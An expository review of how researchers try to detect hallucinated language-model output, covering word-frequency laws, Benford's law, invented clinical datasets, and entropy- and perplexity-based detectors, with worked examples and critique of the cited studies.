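# Distinguishing grounded from fabricated output in language models: statistical signatures and why they are weak evidence of truth

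## What do grounded, fabricated and true mean for a language model's output?

A language model is a computer program that developers train on a very large body of writing. Given any text, it produces a continuation that resembles that writing. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. Much of what they write is correct, but some of it is false and reads just as smoothly, such as a wrong date of birth or an invented dissertation title. Researchers mostly call such output hallucination.

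Researchers have looked for statistical signatures of bad output, meaning measurable properties of the wording, the model's word probabilities, its repeated answers or its internal calculations that differ on average between good and bad output. A reliable signature would let a program flag a doubtful answer without looking anything up. But "bad" can mean unsupported or false, and a signature of missing support doesn't necessarily indicate falsehood.

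### How a model produces text

Models work in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the model takes the text so far and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A sampling procedure draws one token according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the calculation starts again on the longer text. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the steps:

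P(w₁ … wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) treats a model simply as a probability distribution over texts. On this view, it matters no more statistically that a model generates text one word at a time than that people speak one word at a time.

Temperature is a number, T, that controls how predictable the draw is. The procedure raises each probability to the power 1/T, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose three candidate tokens have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 at a temperature of 1. At 0.5, these become about 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02. At 2, they become about 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20. The order of the candidates never changes. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of picking the top token approaches 1.

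At any temperature above zero, the same question can get different answers. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. Three attempts gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong because his birthday is in autumn. Sampling works the same way and produces a well-formed date whether the probabilities come from a date in the training data or only from the general form that birthdays take.

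Kalai and colleagues trace such guesses to two stages of training. In the first, the model learns the patterns of a large corpus. Birthdays follow no pattern, so the model can't infer one that the corpus doesn't contain often enough for it to learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, they predict that the model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage. In the second stage, developers refine the model. They measure progress largely with tests that give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can raise the score but not lower it.

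### Support and truth

A statement is grounded if a supplied source, or what the model learned in training, supports it. It is fabricated if the model presents it as fact without such support. Either kind of statement can be true or false. Suppose someone asks when a town museum opens, and the right answer is 9:00.

| | True | False |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Grounded** | The prompt includes this year's leaflet, with an opening time of 9:00. The model answers 9:00. | The prompt includes an outdated leaflet, with an opening time of 10:00. The model answers 10:00. |
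| **Fabricated** | The model has no leaflet and learned nothing about the museum in training. It answers 9:00 and happens to be right. | The model has no leaflet and learned nothing about the museum in training. It answers 8:30. |

The model's answer followed the outdated leaflet faithfully, so the error came from the source. Training data can cause the same problem. As Kalai and colleagues note, a large corpus inevitably contains errors and half-truths, and a misconception repeated on thousands of web pages gives a model ample support for a false answer. Their proofs assume error-free training data, which real corpora do not provide. Under that assumption, they point out, no factual error can be grounded in the training data, so a perfect test for fabrication would also catch every false answer drawn from memory.

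How often a fabricated statement turns out true depends on the question. A blind guess at someone's birthday is right about once in 365 tries, while a blind guess at a yes-or-no question is right half the time.

Language models sometimes answer wrongly even when the prompt contains enough information to answer correctly. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it returned 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. The word has one D, so the prompt supports neither answer and both count as fabricated.

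Support is fairly easy to check when the source is in the prompt, but much harder when the source is training data. Outsiders can rarely search that data, and finding a fact there would not prove that the model learned it. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) concede in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* that nobody can verify from the outside whether a model has a piece of knowledge, because the model may contain the fact but be unable to retrieve it, or the fact may never have been in the training data. Studies of factual questions therefore tend to grade answers as correct or incorrect without checking whether they are supported.

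### "Hallucination" and "confabulation"

According to Kim and colleagues, early researchers used "hallucination" for text that was unfaithful to a source, such as a summary containing details that were not in the article. As large language models spread, others applied the word to claims that conflict with facts about the world, and some extended it to output that violates instructions or logic. In the museum example, a model that overrides the outdated leaflet and correctly answers 9:00 has hallucinated under the first definition but not the second. The reverse is true of a model that repeats the leaflet.

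Researchers often divide hallucinations into intrinsic and extrinsic, but this does not help much because they define "extrinsic" differently. Kim and colleagues, describing an influential early survey, explain extrinsic hallucinations as information that cannot be verified from the source, which may still be true. Kalai and colleagues define them as output that contradicts the training data or external reality. A correct detail that a model adds to a summary is therefore an extrinsic hallucination under the first definition but may not be a hallucination under the second.

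Researchers also disagree about whether a hallucination has to be confident. Kim and colleagues want to reserve the word for wrong answers that the model gives without expressing doubt. They audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025, and only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. They also surveyed 24 of the first authors, of whom 23 agreed that researchers should separate hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only four reported having done so in their own work. The sample is small, but the gap between agreement and reported practice is wide enough to suggest that a published "hallucination detector" may have learned to detect hedging as much as error.

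"Confabulation", which some researchers prefer, has two conflicting technical meanings. Research on semantic entropy, a method that samples several answers and measures how much their meanings differ, uses the word for a wrong answer that varies arbitrarily from one sample to the next. Kim and colleagues use it for a confident wrong answer that cannot be corrected by rephrasing, changing the instructions or changing the sampling settings. An error that comes back word for word every time fits only Kim and colleagues' definition.

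We can avoid the clash with two plainer terms. An unstable error is a false answer that changes when someone asks the model the same question again, as the three birthdays did. A consistent error is a false answer that the model repeats.

### What a tester can see

The signatures a tester can look for depend on what the tester has access to. Someone who finds a paragraph on a website has only the text, often without the prompt that produced it, and can examine only its word frequencies, digits and phrasing.

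Some providers also return token probabilities, meaning the probability the model gave each token in its answer, and some also return those of the leading alternatives. With the full distribution at a step, a tester can compute the token entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Entropy is low when one token has nearly all the probability and high when many tokens share it.

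Repeated sampling only requires asking a model the same question several times at a temperature above zero, so it works even with a commercial model whose provider discloses no probabilities. Ten answers take about ten times the computation of one, which adds time and expense.

Internal states are the lists of numbers that the network computes between the input text and the next-token probabilities. Reading them requires a running copy of the model, which in practice means being its developer or using a model with downloadable weights. Kim and colleagues call signals from internal states latent, to distinguish them from output-level signals, which come from the answers.

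All of this gives a tester access to the model and its outputs, but not to the museum. With only the model's internal states and an outdated leaflet, the tester cannot find out that the opening time has changed.

### How a test works and how it fails

A distributional test uses a statistical signature to decide whether to flag an output. The tester first collects outputs of a known kind, say a thousand answers that a supplied document supports, and computes one statistic for each, such as the average token probability. These values form the reference distribution. The tester then computes the same statistic for a new answer and flags it if the value lies far in the tail, for example below the 5th percentile. That threshold will also flag about 5% of grounded answers of the same kind. A flag shows only that the answer is unusual, which may be because the model fabricated it or because it contains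 a rare surname.

A false positive is a good output that the test flags, and a missed error is a bad output that it passes. Both depend on what the tester means by good and bad. A test that detects fabrication perfectly would flag the lucky 9:00 and pass the 10:00 from the outdated leaflet. Both results are correct if the test is for support, but if it is for truth, the first is a false positive and the second is a missed error.

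Most detectors give a score instead of a verdict, and researchers usually summarise their quality as an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the chance that the detector scores a random bad output above a random good one. A value of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose a detector gives three false answers suspicion scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three true answers scores of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. That makes nine pairs of one false and one true answer:

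| | True answer, 0.7 | True answer, 0.3 | True answer, 0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **False answer, 0.9** | right order | right order | right order |
| **False answer, 0.6** | wrong order | right order | right order |
| **False answer, 0.4** | wrong order | right order | right order |

Seven of the nine pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 7/9, or about 0.78. (A tie would count as half.) The AUROC measures how well the detector ranks the answers, but it doesn't determine which threshold to use. If the tester flags everything above 0.5, the detector catches two false answers, misses one and wrongly flags one true answer. At 0.35, it catches all three false answers and still wrongly flags one true answer. At 0.8, it wrongly flags none but misses two of the three false answers. The AUROC also doesn't depend on how common false answers are, although the usefulness of a flag does.

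### How often leading models are wrong

Current models still make factual errors, and the rate depends heavily on the questions and on how readily a model declines to answer. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark launched by the testing company Artificial Analysis in October 2026, contains difficult factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its net score rewards correct answers, penalises wrong ones and does not penalise refusals. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%, and a net score of 46. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the best net score, 54. If the net score is the percentage correct minus the percentage wrong, Claude Fable 5.1 answered about 22% of the questions wrongly. Gemini 4 Carbon got about 59% right and about 5% wrong, and gave no answer or a partial one to the rest.

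Artificial Analysis calculates this benchmark's "hallucination rate" by dividing the number of wrong answers by the number of answers that were not fully correct. The rate is 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and, on the figures above, roughly 70% for Claude Fable 5.1. The share of all Claude Fable 5.1's answers that are wrong is about a third of its hallucination rate.

Models have clearly improved. When the benchmark first appeared, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that leading models were right only slightly more often than wrong. The 2026 version is harder because the company removed questions that had become too easy. But newer models do not always make fewer errors. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 declines factual questions less often than Mythos 5 did, and so gives more correct answers and more incorrect ones.

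Developers' own figures can be much lower and are harder to interpret. OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%, against 12.2% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company changed Astra's figure to 2% within hours and then back to 4.2%. A spokesperson said that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points with the exact model version and test run, which is as much as the whole reported rate. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, quoted in the article, complained that OpenAI had not even disclosed the number of test items. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test on conversations in which users of earlier models had reported factual errors. OpenAI warns that these conversations are especially prone to error, so error rates on them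 should be much higher than in ordinary use.

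## Do word frequencies or digits in the text give fabrication away?

The simplest tests use only the text of an answer. A program counts how often each word or digit occurs and compares the counts with those from a much larger body of writing. The usual comparison is with Zipf's law for words and Benford's law for digits. Auditors already use Benford's law to look for invented figures, and in 2026 two researchers proposed a test for language model output in the tradition of Zipf's law.

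### Zipf's law and Mandelbrot's formula

If someone counts every word in a long text and sorts the words from most to least common, the counts fall in a regular way. The linguist George Zipf observed that a word's frequency is roughly proportional to 1 divided by its rank. The second most common word appears about half as often as the most common one, and the tenth about a tenth as often. The mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot later gave a more flexible formula:

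f(r) = C / (r + q)^s

Here r is the rank, f(r) is the frequency and C sets the overall scale. The number q flattens the top of the list, which holds words like "the" and "of", and s controls how steeply the frequencies fall further down. Setting q to 0 and s to 1 gives Zipf's law. Mandelbrot derived the formula by assuming that rarer words take more effort to transmit, with the effort growing as the logarithm of r + q. A sender who wants the most varied messages for a given average effort would then use words with these frequencies.

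In *The Surprising Universality of LLM Outputs*, Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026) fitted the formula to text from six models: GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Mistral Large, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They gave each model 100 prompts, 20 from each of five domains (news, biomedicine, law, computer code and social media), and collected about 77,000 to 236,000 tokens per model. They split all the text into tokens the same way, then built six frequency tables for each model, one per domain and one for all domains combined.

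The fit had an R² above 0.94 in 34 of the 36 tables. R² here is the share of the variation in the logarithm of the frequency that the curve accounts for, so 1 would be a perfect fit. Mandelbrot's formula also scored better than plain Zipf in 35 of the 36 tables, on a standard criterion that penalises the extra parameter.

The curves were similar, but q for the combined tables ranged from 1.63 for Mistral Large to 3.69 for GPT-5.1. With GPT-5.1's values, the formula predicts that the most common token appears about three times as often as the tenth, compared with ten times under Zipf's law. Subject matter changed the curve more than the choice of model did. For example, the curve for GPT-5.1's news text was closer to the one for news text from the much smaller Qwen 2.5 7B than to the one for GPT-5.1's code.

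The researchers fitted each of these curves to thousands of tokens at once without separating true statements from false ones, so each curve describes both.

### Random letters fit too

A close fit to such a curve is also easy to get. Berman (2025) analyses meaningless text in *Random Text, Zipf's Law, Critical Length, and Implications for Large Language Models*. A program draws each symbol independently from an alphabet and a space, and any run of letters between two spaces counts as a word.

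Suppose there are 26 equally likely letters and 18% of the symbols are spaces. There are 26 possible one-letter words, 676 two-letter words and 17,576 three-letter words. Each extra letter multiplies the number of possible words by 26, so it moves a typical word about 26 times further down the ranking. It also makes any particular word about 32 times rarer, because the program must draw a letter and not a space (a chance of 82%) and must draw the right letter out of 26. A word 26 times further down the list is therefore about 32 times rarer, which is close to what Zipf's law predicts. In general, with m letters and a probability b of drawing a space, the frequency falls as

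p(r) ∝ 1 / r^α, where α = 1 − ln(1 − b) / ln m

In the example, α is about 1.06. Zipf's law has an exponent of 1.

Mandelbrot and the psychologist George Miller were already studying random text of this kind in the 1950s. Unlike real language, it contains, for example, long runs of a single letter, and all words of the same length are equally common. Neither difference is visible in the frequency curve alone, and Berman concludes that a Zipf-like curve in a model's output is no evidence of understanding. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin accept part of this. They cite a theorem that any large sample of independent draws will fit a Mandelbrot curve over a limited range of ranks, but argue that their result goes further because one curve fits almost the whole range for all six models. Even if it does, the result describes how models use vocabulary, and random letters show that vocabulary statistics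 can look normal when nothing in the text is true or even meaningful.

A poor fit can also have causes unrelated to fabrication. Mikhaylovskiy (2025) found in *Zipf’s and Heaps’ Laws for Tokens and LLM-generated Texts* that model output follows Zipf's law only within a narrow range of temperatures, which differs from model to model. A text that departs from the law may therefore come from a model running at a temperature outside that model's range.

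### From a curve to a score

To score a single passage, Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin compare two rankings. A token's global rank is its position in a frequency table that they built from 4 billion tokens of Wikipedia. Its local rank is its position in a frequency table of the passage itself. They call the gap between the two the rank deviation:

Δ = log₂(global rank / local rank)

Rank deviation is measured in bits, and each additional bit means the ratio between the two ranks doubles. "Phosphorylation" has a global rank of about 45,000. If it ranks third in a short paragraph on biochemistry, its rank deviation is log₂(45,000 / 3), or about 14 bits. A word like "the" ranks near the top of both lists, so its deviation is about zero. The phosphorylation example is the researchers' own, and it also shows a problem with the measure, because a paragraph about phosphorylation ought to contain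 the word.

When token probabilities are available, the method combines them with the reference distribution:

combined score ∝ P_model(token | context) × P_reference(token)^β

P_reference is the probability that Mandelbrot's formula gives a token based on its global rank. The program adds logarithms, log P_model + β log P_reference, because the reference probabilities are so small that they would have almost no effect in a simple subtraction. A token scores well only if the model gave it a high probability in this context and it is common in general.

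The exponent β controls how much the reference counts. In principle, it should equal 1 divided by the variance of the rank deviations in ordinary text from the same domain, which makes it small where rare words are normal. The researchers estimated values from 0.05 for code to 0.12 for news, but they set β to 1 in their main tests, giving the reference roughly 9 to 20 times the weight they had calculated. Switching to the calculated values raised the AUROC on three of five test sets and lowered it on two, by less than 0.03 in each case, so the weighting seems to matter very little even though it is the most theoretically elaborate part of the method.

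### What the score picks up

The main test used FRANK, a collection of 2,246 news summaries in which human annotators had marked 6,356 errors and sorted them by type. FRANK counts a detail as an error if the article does not support it, so the test measures support. The score's AUROC was only 0.585, and it was highest (0.646) for names and other entities absent from the article.

TruthfulQA measures truth with 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. Using the score to choose among the candidate answers raised accuracy from 61.4% to 63.8%, or about 20 more correct answers. On HaluEval, a third benchmark, the score did no better than chance on summaries and added 0.017 to the AUROC for dialogue. On the question-answering part, the effect of answer length was much larger than that of the score.

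The averages hide large differences between kinds of error:

| Kind of error | Test set | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answer depends on the date | TruthfulQA | 0.940 |
| Answer depends on the place | TruthfulQA | 0.821 |
| Entity absent from the article | FRANK | 0.646 |
| One entity substituted for another | FRANK | 0.562 |
| Science, politics and psychology | TruthfulQA | 0.42 to 0.45 |

The highest figures deserve some caution because TruthfulQA divides its questions into 38 categories, averaging about 21 questions each, and with that many small groups a few will score very well by luck. In the subjects with figures below 0.5, false answers had, on average, slightly more normal word statistics than true ones.

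For example, changing the city in "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" to London makes the sentence false but barely changes its average rank deviation. If Paris were the 1,000th most common token in the reference table and London the 700th, their rank deviations would differ by log₂(1,000 / 700), or about half a bit, since each city appears once in its sentence and so has the same local rank. Averaged over the six words, the difference is less than a tenth of a bit. It is also in the wrong direction, because London is more common and the false sentence therefore looks slightly more normal. In the true sentence "Gustave Eiffel was born in Dijon", the city would look far more suspicious. If Dijon had a rank of 30,000, its deviation would be about five bits higher than that of Paris. A tester who has token probabilities might notice that the model gave "London" a low one, but that information comes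 from the model, not from the word frequencies.

Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin also tested individual entities. They extracted 985 names, dates and quantities from 500 FRANK summaries and labelled them in two ways. The strict label counted an entity as unsupported if its exact form did not appear in the article. Under this label, 414 entities were unsupported, and every version of the score had an AUROC of about 0.37, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing. This is probably because the strict label also counts harmless rewording as unsupported. For example, a summary that says "US" where the article says "United States" uses a more common form rather than a rarer one.

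The relaxed label counted an entity as unsupported only if none of its content words appeared in the article. The researchers applied it only to people, organisations and places such as cities and countries, which left 550 entities, 66 of them unsupported. Here the scores did better than guessing. The simplest version, which used rarity in Wikipedia with no model probabilities and no comparison with the source, did best at 0.622, while the more complicated versions reached 0.580 and 0.606. With only 66 unsupported names, a standard approximation puts the 95% interval around 0.622 at roughly 0.55 to 0.70, so the order of the three versions could be chance. The researchers also changed the label and the selection of entities at the same time, so it is hard to tell which change improved the result. Still, one plausible mechanism is that an invented surname is more likely to be rare than a name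 the reader would expect.

Mandelbrot's formula gives rarer tokens lower probabilities, and so does a plain count of how often each token occurs in Wikipedia. The two methods would therefore rank single-token names identically and have the same AUROC on them. They could rank longer names slightly differently. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin did not compare their score with plain word frequency, but they name this as the first comparison for later work. Until someone runs it, there is little reason to think that the formula detects anything a frequency list would not.

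### Three tiers of error and a first filter

To explain the pattern, the researchers sort errors by how each should affect the word statistics. Tier 1 errors bring in unusual words, such as unsupported names, rare terms and made-up quantities, and the researchers expect an AUROC between 0.60 and 0.95 for these. Tier 1.5 errors, such as a wrong relationship between two people, change the vocabulary only partly, and the expected range is 0.55 to 0.65. Tier 2 errors are false claims in the normal vocabulary of their subject, and the researchers expect detection to be no better than chance. Detection of FRANK's Tier 2 errors was indeed at chance. The researchers write that the scheme would be refuted if a purely distributional test reliably detected such errors.

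Their figures support the order of the tiers less well than they suggest. When they scored all the FRANK errors by one common procedure in a second analysis, the version that uses only ranks reached 0.604 for wrong relations (Tier 1.5) and 0.579 for faulty links between sentences, which had been at chance in the main test. The score for entities absent from the article, the main example of Tier 1, fell from 0.646 to 0.559. The measured differences between the tiers therefore depend on how the tester adds up the scores, although the idea behind the tiers is sound, as the example of the two cities shows.

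Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin propose the score as a first filter that picks out passages for slower and better tests, not as a fact-checker. The main argument for it is speed, since it takes about 2.6 microseconds per token on an ordinary processor. They estimate that a detector that samples five extra answers takes around 20 seconds per passage, with an AUROC of about 0.75, and that their own method is up to 100,000 times faster. That speed advantage assumes that another program has already picked out the names. With that step included, their method takes 10.5 milliseconds per passage, which is still about 2,000 times faster.

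A filter is only useful if it flags the passages that contain errors. Suppose the scores of good and bad summaries follow bell curves of the same width. With an AUROC of 0.585, a threshold that flags 10% of the good summaries would flag only about 16% of the bad ones, leaving the rest unchecked. The researchers report that on FRANK, sending 10% of the summaries to a slower detector kept most of the accuracy of running it on all of them. They call this result preliminary, and we don't expect it to hold generally with an AUROC this low.

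The three benchmarks date from 2023 or earlier, before any of the six models came out, so the study does not show whether the score detects errors by the models whose word frequencies it describes. The researchers also have a commercial interest, since both are principals of Evolutionairy AI and of an asset manager that owns shares in it, and a patent application on the method is in preparation. To their credit, they disclose this, list most of the weaknesses above themselves, and have published their code and frequency table.

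### Benford's law

Digits have a regularity of their own. In many collections of numbers, the first digit is far more often small than large. Benford's law gives the probability that a number begins with the digit d:

P(d) = log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

About 30.1% of the numbers begin with 1, 17.6% with 2 and 4.6% with 9. Steady growth helps explain this pattern. A town that grows by 3% a year takes about 23 years to go from 10,000 to 20,000 people, but less than four to go from 90,000 to 100,000. Its population therefore begins with a 1 for much longer than with a 9.

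The astronomer Simon Newcomb noticed the pattern now called Benford's law in 1881, when he saw that the early pages of printed logarithm tables were the most worn. The physicist Frank Benford confirmed it in 1938 on about 20,000 values, including the sizes of rivers and populations. *Investigating and preventing scientific misconduct using Benford's Law* also lists counts of disease cases, earthquake depths and financial data as examples. But many numbers do not follow the law. *Significant Digits* (2023), which applies it to blockchain fraud, gives local telephone numbers as an exception. Rounding can also distort digits.

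Crone and Green (2025) set out demanding conditions in *Tools of the data detective*, a review of statistical tests for invented data in psychology. The data should ideally range from 1 to 100,000, with little rounding, and there should be at least 250 values. Data that follow a bell curve, as adult heights roughly do, are unsuitable. Crone and Green conclude that psychological data rarely meet these conditions.

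The number of values matters because a test on few numbers misses a lot, while a test on very many flags almost any deviation. In *How Much Is Too Much?*, Cano-Rodríguez (2025) started with datasets that fit Benford's law perfectly and replaced some values with ones whose first digits were all equally likely. For the common chi-squared test to be expected to flag the dataset at the 5% level, about 39% of the values had to be replaced in a dataset of 100, but less than 0.5% in a dataset of a million. An ordinary chatbot answer might contain a dozen numbers, and the test could be expected to flag them only if nearly all had evenly spread first digits.

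Even on suitable amounts of data, digit tests have a mixed record. Crone and Green describe early experiments in which Benford's law failed to expose meaningless random numbers that people had made up. It did better when people invented numbers with a meaning, such as regression results, and researchers have since used it to tell retracted studies from genuine ones in medicine, economics, accounting and biology. But in *Detection of data fabrication using statistical tools*, digit tests performed at chance in distinguishing 21 genuine datasets from the Stroop task, a classic psychology experiment, from 28 that the study's participants had fabricated. Tests of whether the variances, correlations and effect sizes were plausible did fairly well to excellently on the same data.

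### Models inherit the skew

Investigators who use Benford's law usually assume that the digits in invented numbers are too evenly spread. Language models may not fit that assumption, because they learn from text whose digits are already skewed. Shao, Lu and Yang (2025), in *Benford's Curse*, found that the digits in a 22.4-terabyte public training corpus closely followed Benford's law. They then tested six open-weight models on seven kinds of arithmetic problem, with more than 1,000 problems of each kind, chosen so that each digit from 0 to 9 appeared equally often in the correct answers.

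The models still produced too many small digits. In answers from Mistral-7B, the digit 1 often made up more than 12% of the digits, compared with the 10% expected from an unbiased model, and 8 and 9 were much too rare. The skew was stronger in the mistakes. Shao and colleagues looked at the first digit where a wrong answer differed from the right one, and found that the distribution of those digits came close to Benford's law. In one example, Llama 3.1 8B had to double the last number in a list that ended 2.95, 1.81, 8.26, but wrongly identified 1.81 as the last number.

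To find out whether the skew causes errors, Shao and colleagues switched off the 0.01% of the network's units that most strongly favoured the digit 1. This corrected between 0.2% and 5% of the answers, depending on the model and task, but it also made some correct answers wrong, and overall accuracy changed by less than 1.5 percentage points in either direction. The skew is therefore real but probably explains only a small share of the wrong answers. The researchers say they have not proved that the training data caused the skew, since that would require training models on altered data. Their models had 7 to 9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and newer models may make fewer such errors.

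Arithmetic errors count as fabrication, like the miscounted Ds in "DEEPSEEK", yet their wrong digits lean towards the Benford distribution, which investigators treat as a sign of genuine data. Invented statistics about, say, a country's exports might lean the same way, although Shao and colleagues did not test this. If they do, a good match with Benford's law would be no reason to believe the statistics.

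### Invented datasets

A table of invented data gives a tester more to check than a single answer does. Pesquisa FAPESP's *Study shows potential for ChatGPT to fabricate and defraud clinical trial results* (2024) describes a 2023 demonstration in which Italian eye researchers had GPT-4 invent the records of 300 patients in a trial of two corneal transplant operations. The invented data favoured one operation, but a real trial with 77 participants had found similar results for both. Two statisticians at the University of Manchester examined the records at the request of the journal *Nature* and found patients whose recorded sex did not match their names, too many ages ending in 7 or 8, and no correlation between eye tests before and after surgery.

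The blog post *Can ChatGPT generate a RCT dataset that isn’t recognized by forensic experts?* (RCT means randomised controlled trial) re-examined the same data and found other flaws. No values were missing, which almost never happens in real patient records, and some planned operations took place at weekends. The second and third digits of two measurements were unevenly distributed, though according to the post, Benford's law does not apply to such data. Unlike the Manchester statisticians, its author would not expect a strong correlation between vision before and after the operation, so even specialists can differ over whether a pattern in medical data is suspicious.

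Some of the same Italian researchers ran a larger follow-up test, *Exploring Detection Methods for Synthetic Medical Datasets Created With a Large Language Model* (Taloni, Coco and colleagues, 2025). They had GPT-4o produce 12 datasets for three fictional eye trials and ran 304 forensic checks on them, of which 103 (34%) found signs of fabrication. Only seven of these were repetitive patterns in last digits. Another 33 were mismatches between names and gender, first visits at weekends and wrongly calculated ages. Finding those takes knowledge of names, clinics and calendars. All the datasets were synthetic, so the 34% does not measure how often the same checks would flag an honest trial with sloppy records. For this reason, Crone and Green insist that an anomaly alone is never enough to conclude that someone has invented data.

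Some datasets that Taloni and colleagues invented also passed the team's forensic checks for authenticity, and *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* warns that fabricated patient records can be statistically plausible enough to escape automated detection.

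## Are the model's word probabilities different when it fabricates?

The probabilities a model computes at each step depend on the model and the question, unlike word frequencies, which depend only on the text. Asked for the capital of Italy, a model that has learned the answer should put nearly all its probability on "Rome". Asked for the birthday of an obscure engineer, it should spread the probability over many dates. Detectors based on this difference take little compute because they need only one answer per question. Most of them start from three related quantities.

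### Entropy and perplexity

The formula for token entropy is:

H = −Σ p(v) ln p(v)

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary, and ln is the natural logarithm. If a step has only four possible tokens, probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give an entropy of about 0.17. Equal probabilities of 0.25 give ln 4, or about 1.39, the highest entropy possible with four tokens.

Length-normalised entropy is the average of the token entropies over a whole answer. Perplexity uses only the probabilities of the m tokens that the model actually chose:

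perplexity = exp(−(1/m) Σ ln p(chosen token))

If three chosen tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, their product is 0.36 and the perplexity is 0.36^(−1/3), or about 1.41. A model that was certain at every step would have a perplexity of 1.

Bar-Shalom, Frasca and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Next Token Probabilities* that perplexity doesn't measure how probability is distributed among the tokens the model didn't choose. If the chosen token has a probability of 0.5, the remaining 0.5 may belong to one other token or be split evenly among 50. Perplexity is the same in both cases, but entropy is 0.69 nats in the first and 2.65 nats in the second.

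### Why fabrication should spread the probability, and why it may not

Entropy is low when training supports an answer well, because few next tokens are plausible in that context, and it rises when support is weak. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for Adam Kalai, which is consistent with high entropy.

But a model can give the same fact every time and still vary how it words it. An answer about the museum could start with "The", "It" or "Doors". If each has a probability of one third, the entropy of the first token is 1.10 even if the model always gives the same opening time. Most tokens in an answer don't state a fact, so averaging over them can hide a difference in the ones that do. Imagine a ten-token answer in which only one token states the time. If the other nine have an average entropy of 0.3, and the time has an entropy of 0.1 when the model has learned it and 1.5 when it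 hasn't, the average for the answer rises only from 0.28 to 0.42. One extra choice of wording could raise it as much. For this reason, *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) pairs token entropy with semantic entropy, which compares meanings.

A false answer can also have low entropy. A model that copies 10:00 from the outdated leaflet has a clear source for it, so it will probably concentrate its probability on that time. These quantities measure the model's uncertainty about the next token, which may come from missing support, a free choice of wording or a question with several right answers.

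### The Calibrated Entropy Score

*Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026), by Villani, Deshpande and colleagues at JPMorganChase, is the most thorough recent study of token entropy. It develops a test for hallucinations based on the distribution of token entropy.

To build the reference distribution, they collect a model's answers to questions with known solutions, and another language model judges which answers are correct. They pool the token entropies from the correct answers and compute a cumulative curve, F₀(z), which gives the share of tokens with an entropy of z or less. The null hypothesis is that the entropies in a new answer come from this distribution. If they differ too much from it, the test rejects the hypothesis and flags the answer.

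A standard way to compare two distributions is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance. The tester draws both cumulative curves on one chart and takes the largest vertical gap between them. The distance is 0 if the curves are identical and 1 if the two sets of values do not overlap at all. A short answer has too few tokens for this to work well, and the researchers found a median AUROC of only 0.555 when they used it on single answers. They therefore use a different formula:

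score = √(F₀(mean entropy) × F₀(maximum entropy))

For example, an answer with token entropies of 0.05, 0.10, 1.40, 0.20 and 0.25 has a mean of 0.40 and a maximum of 1.40. If 75% of the reference tokens have an entropy of 0.40 or less and 96% have an entropy of 1.40 or less, the score is √(0.75 × 0.96), or about 0.85. A higher score is more suspicious. The mean reflects general uncertainty, and the maximum can reveal a single uncertain word in an otherwise confident sentence.

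Because a longer answer has more chances to contain a high value, a score based on the maximum tends to rise with length even when the answer is correct. If tokens were independent, a correct answer of five tokens would have an 18% chance of containing at least one value above the 96th percentile of the reference distribution. With 50 tokens, the chance would be 87%.

### Results on 80 combinations of model and question set

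Villani and colleagues tested ten models. Six were open-weight models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, and four were OpenAI models accessed through a commercial API (GPT-4o mini and the full, mini and nano versions of GPT-4.1). The eight question sets covered biomedicine, trivia, reading comprehension and school mathematics. The researchers used 500 answers for each combination of model and question set, or 300 for one of the mathematics sets. A judge compared each answer with a known solution, and the researchers labelled the answers "faithful" or "hallucinated" on that basis. The labels therefore show whether an answer was false, not whether the model fabricated it.

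The results for Llama 3 8B are typical:

| Question set | Calibrated Entropy Score (AUROC) | Perplexity (AUROC) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SVAMP (arithmetic word problems) | 0.790 | 0.781 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.719 | 0.727 |
| CoQA (conversational questions) | 0.693 | 0.686 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.684 | 0.668 |
| SQuAD (reading comprehension) | 0.650 | 0.652 |
| DROP (reasoning about a passage) | 0.627 | 0.606 |
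| BioASQ (biomedicine) | 0.584 | 0.582 |
| NQ-Open (search queries) | 0.567 | 0.574 |

Each figure has a standard deviation of roughly 0.025 to 0.05, which is larger than any difference between the two columns. Over all 80 combinations, the median AUROC was 0.653 for the new score and 0.652 for perplexity. The new score also did about as well as several methods that sample ten answers to each question, though this may reflect the weakness of those methods as much as the strength of the new score.

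Perplexity and length-normalised entropy have the same AUROC to three decimal places in all 80 combinations. Two different quantities are unlikely to agree so closely, so the study may have calculated perplexity from the average entropy instead of from the chosen tokens. If so, the comparison actually shows that adding the maximum and the reference curve barely improves on the average entropy alone.

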